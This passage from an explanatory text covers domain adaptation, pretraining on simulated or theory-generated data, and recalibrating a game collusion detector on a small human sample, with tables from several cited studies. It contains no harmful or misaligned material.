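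Weighting hardly changed accuracy even under covariate shift, the problem it is meant to solve, because the classifier was flexible enough to do well on both kinds of data without it. Weighting helped significantly with a simpler linear classifier.

On the real data sets, covariance matching did at least as well as ordinary training every time and averaged about 4 points better. Training on labelled target data would have gained about 22 points. Weighting usually made little difference, possibly because parts of the target data had no counterpart in the source data.

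Lalou and colleagues also tested neural networks that learn their own features. Adversarial training raised accuracy from 85% to 90% on digits and by 1–2 points on photographs of objects, but lowered it from 54% to 41% on brain signals, where there was little data. Covariance matching inside the network raised accuracy to 93% on digits and changed it little elsewhere.

Choosing an adaptation method and its settings is hard without target labels. In *Towards Practical Algorithm Selection for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Medical Imaging*, Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026) trained networks with ten adaptation methods on brain scans and chest X-rays, and saved many versions of each. The best available version was 90.8% accurate on average. Choosing the version with the lowest error on the source data gave 80.7%, and the best existing selection rule gave 81.5%. The paper's own rule, which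 chooses the version that agrees most with a vote among promising candidates, gave 84.5%.

Scoring candidate detectors trained on simulated players against a few hundred labelled human matches might help more than a better adaptation method would.

### Pretraining on simulated choices

Under conditional shift, the classifier needs labelled human matches to learn what a behaviour means among people. Adding these matches to a large simulated data set may not be enough. If the company adds 100 honest people to 5,000 simulated honest players, the sparing rate among all honest players rises only from 5% to 5.5%, although the rate among people is 30%. A network that can tell people from simulated players may learn more than this combined rate suggests, and mixing did improve calibration in the hotel game. Another option is to pretrain on simulated data and then fine-tune on human data alone, so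 that the human data influence the network last.

Bourgin and colleagues did this in the study of gambles described earlier. Their cognitive model, BEAST, combines a gamble's expected value with tendencies such as fearing the worst outcome or treating all outcomes as equally likely. They fine-tuned the network in very small steps so that fine-tuning wouldn't erase what it had learned from BEAST.

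On the 30 test problems of a 2015 prediction competition, the network pretrained on BEAST and fine-tuned on human data had a mean squared error of 0.0053, compared with 0.0099 for BEAST itself. A network trained only on the small human data set had an error of 0.0739, so the network needed pretraining to beat BEAST.

To measure how much human data this saves, Bourgin and colleagues collected 242,879 choices on 13,006 problems and trained the same kind of network with and without pretraining.

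| Human problems used for training | Reduction in error from pretraining |
|---|---|
| About 100 | 0.023 (from 0.039 to 0.016) |
| About 2,600 | 0.0009 |
| About 5,200 | 0.0003 |
| About 10,400 | 0.00002 (from 0.00947 to 0.00945) |

With human data from about 400 problems, the pretrained network had a lower error than a random forest trained on all 10,400. The benefit of pretraining had practically disappeared when the network was trained on the full data set, but pretraining did no harm, because the human data could correct BEAST's errors.

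Pretraining on a theory's predictions reduces the need for new human data only if the theory is good. Psychologists developed BEAST to explain patterns found in decades of experiments, so pretraining on its predictions indirectly reuses their data. For most games, nobody has an equally good theory of how people cheat. The network also predicted average choices for new problems of the same kind, which is easier than judging an individual player.

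In *Language Models Trained to Do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024) generated training data from arithmetic instead of a theory of human behaviour. They trained a small language model on a million equations like those needed to calculate a gamble's expected value, such as 0.5 × 100 = 50. The numbers followed realistic distributions, with small amounts of money more common than large ones. They then froze the model, gave it the calculations for each human decision, and fitted a simple regression to predict people's choices from its internal activity. The table shows how much of the variation in those choices each model explained.

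| | Gambles, large data set | Gambles, small data set | Money now or later, small data set | Money now or later, large data set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on arithmetic | 70.8% | 65.5% | 67.8% | 95.5% |
| Trained on arithmetic with corrupted answers | 61.4% | 33.8% | 60.7% | 80.1% |
| Untrained | 21.0% | 28.4% | 10.8% | 21.1% |
| Standard psychological model | 51.5% | 54.2% | 53.4% | 36.1% |
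| Llama-3-70B, reading the problem as text | 66.2% | 55.7% | 66.5% | 98.0% |
| Network trained on human choices | 82.7% | 97.8% | 60.6% | 94.0% |

The realistic distributions mattered far less than correct answers, and less than the paper's emphasis on them suggests. With evenly distributed numbers, the model explained 1.5 to 3.8 points less on three data sets and slightly more on the fourth.

The regression still needed data on human choices. The figures also measure how well each model fits those choices, which may make the network trained directly on them look better than it is. But the result suggests that pretraining data can be useful without imitating people. A cheating detector might first learn to calculate what a player could have known from the visible cards, then learn from human labels what suspicious play looks like.

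### Recalibrating on a small human sample

With too few labels to retrain a detector, researchers can still correct its probabilities. Temperature scaling, described earlier, moves a probability towards or away from 50% but never across it, so it can't turn a 94% chance of collusion into 4%. A more flexible correction is

p′ = 1 / (1 + e^−(as + b)),

where s is the logarithm of the odds that the detector gives and p′ is the corrected probability. The offset b raises or lowers all the odds by the same factor, and the slope a makes the detector more or less confident.

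The table shows the results of applying several corrections to the collusion detector when 2% of people collude and people behave differently from the simulated players. The last two rows are for the case where there are enough human labels to find the best constants.

| | Probability of collusion if the player spares an opponent | Probability if not | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
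| True values among people | 3.9% | 1.2% | |
| Detector calibrated on the simulation | 94% | 17% | 0.39 |
| Corrected for label shift, using the estimate of 34% | 89% | 10% | 0.32 |
| Corrected for label shift, using the true 2% | 25% | 0.4% | 0.07 |
| Offset fitted to human labels | 6.3% | 0.1% | 0.015 |
| Offset and slope fitted to human labels | 3.9% | 1.2% | 0 |

Correcting for the true share of colluders removes most of the error, but the detector still overestimates the risk for players who spare an opponent, because the correction doesn't account for honest people who do so out of kindness. Fitting the offset to labels works better because it uses the detector's actual mistakes on people. Fitting the slope as well corrects the remaining exaggeration. These two constants can remove all the error here only because the detector has two possible inputs, and a real detector would still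 have some error.

A random sample of 400 people would contain about eight colluders, enough to estimate the odds of collusion to within a factor of about two. On average, five of the eight would have spared an opponent. These numbers are too small to estimate the slope reliably, so it would be safer to fit only the offset. If researchers label a larger share of flagged players than of unflagged ones, they also have to weight the labels, as in a stratified audit. Otherwise the offset mostly corrects the detector's mistakes on flagged players, whose risk the detector exaggerates most. With equal numbers of flagged and unflagged players and no weights, the corrected probabilities for the whole population would average about 1.6% instead of the true 2%.

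After recalibration, no player's probability of collusion exceeds 50%, so the detector should no longer be used to accuse anyone automatically. It could still help reviewers decide whom to check. If they checked players who had spared an opponent, one in 26 would be a colluder, compared with one in 50 if they picked players at random.

Recalibration doesn't make the detector better at telling colluders from honest players. As long as the slope is positive, the order of the players stays the same, so the AUROC among people stays at 0.65, compared with 0.875 in the simulation. To raise it, the company would need features that better separate human colluders from honest people, and enough labels to learn how to use them.
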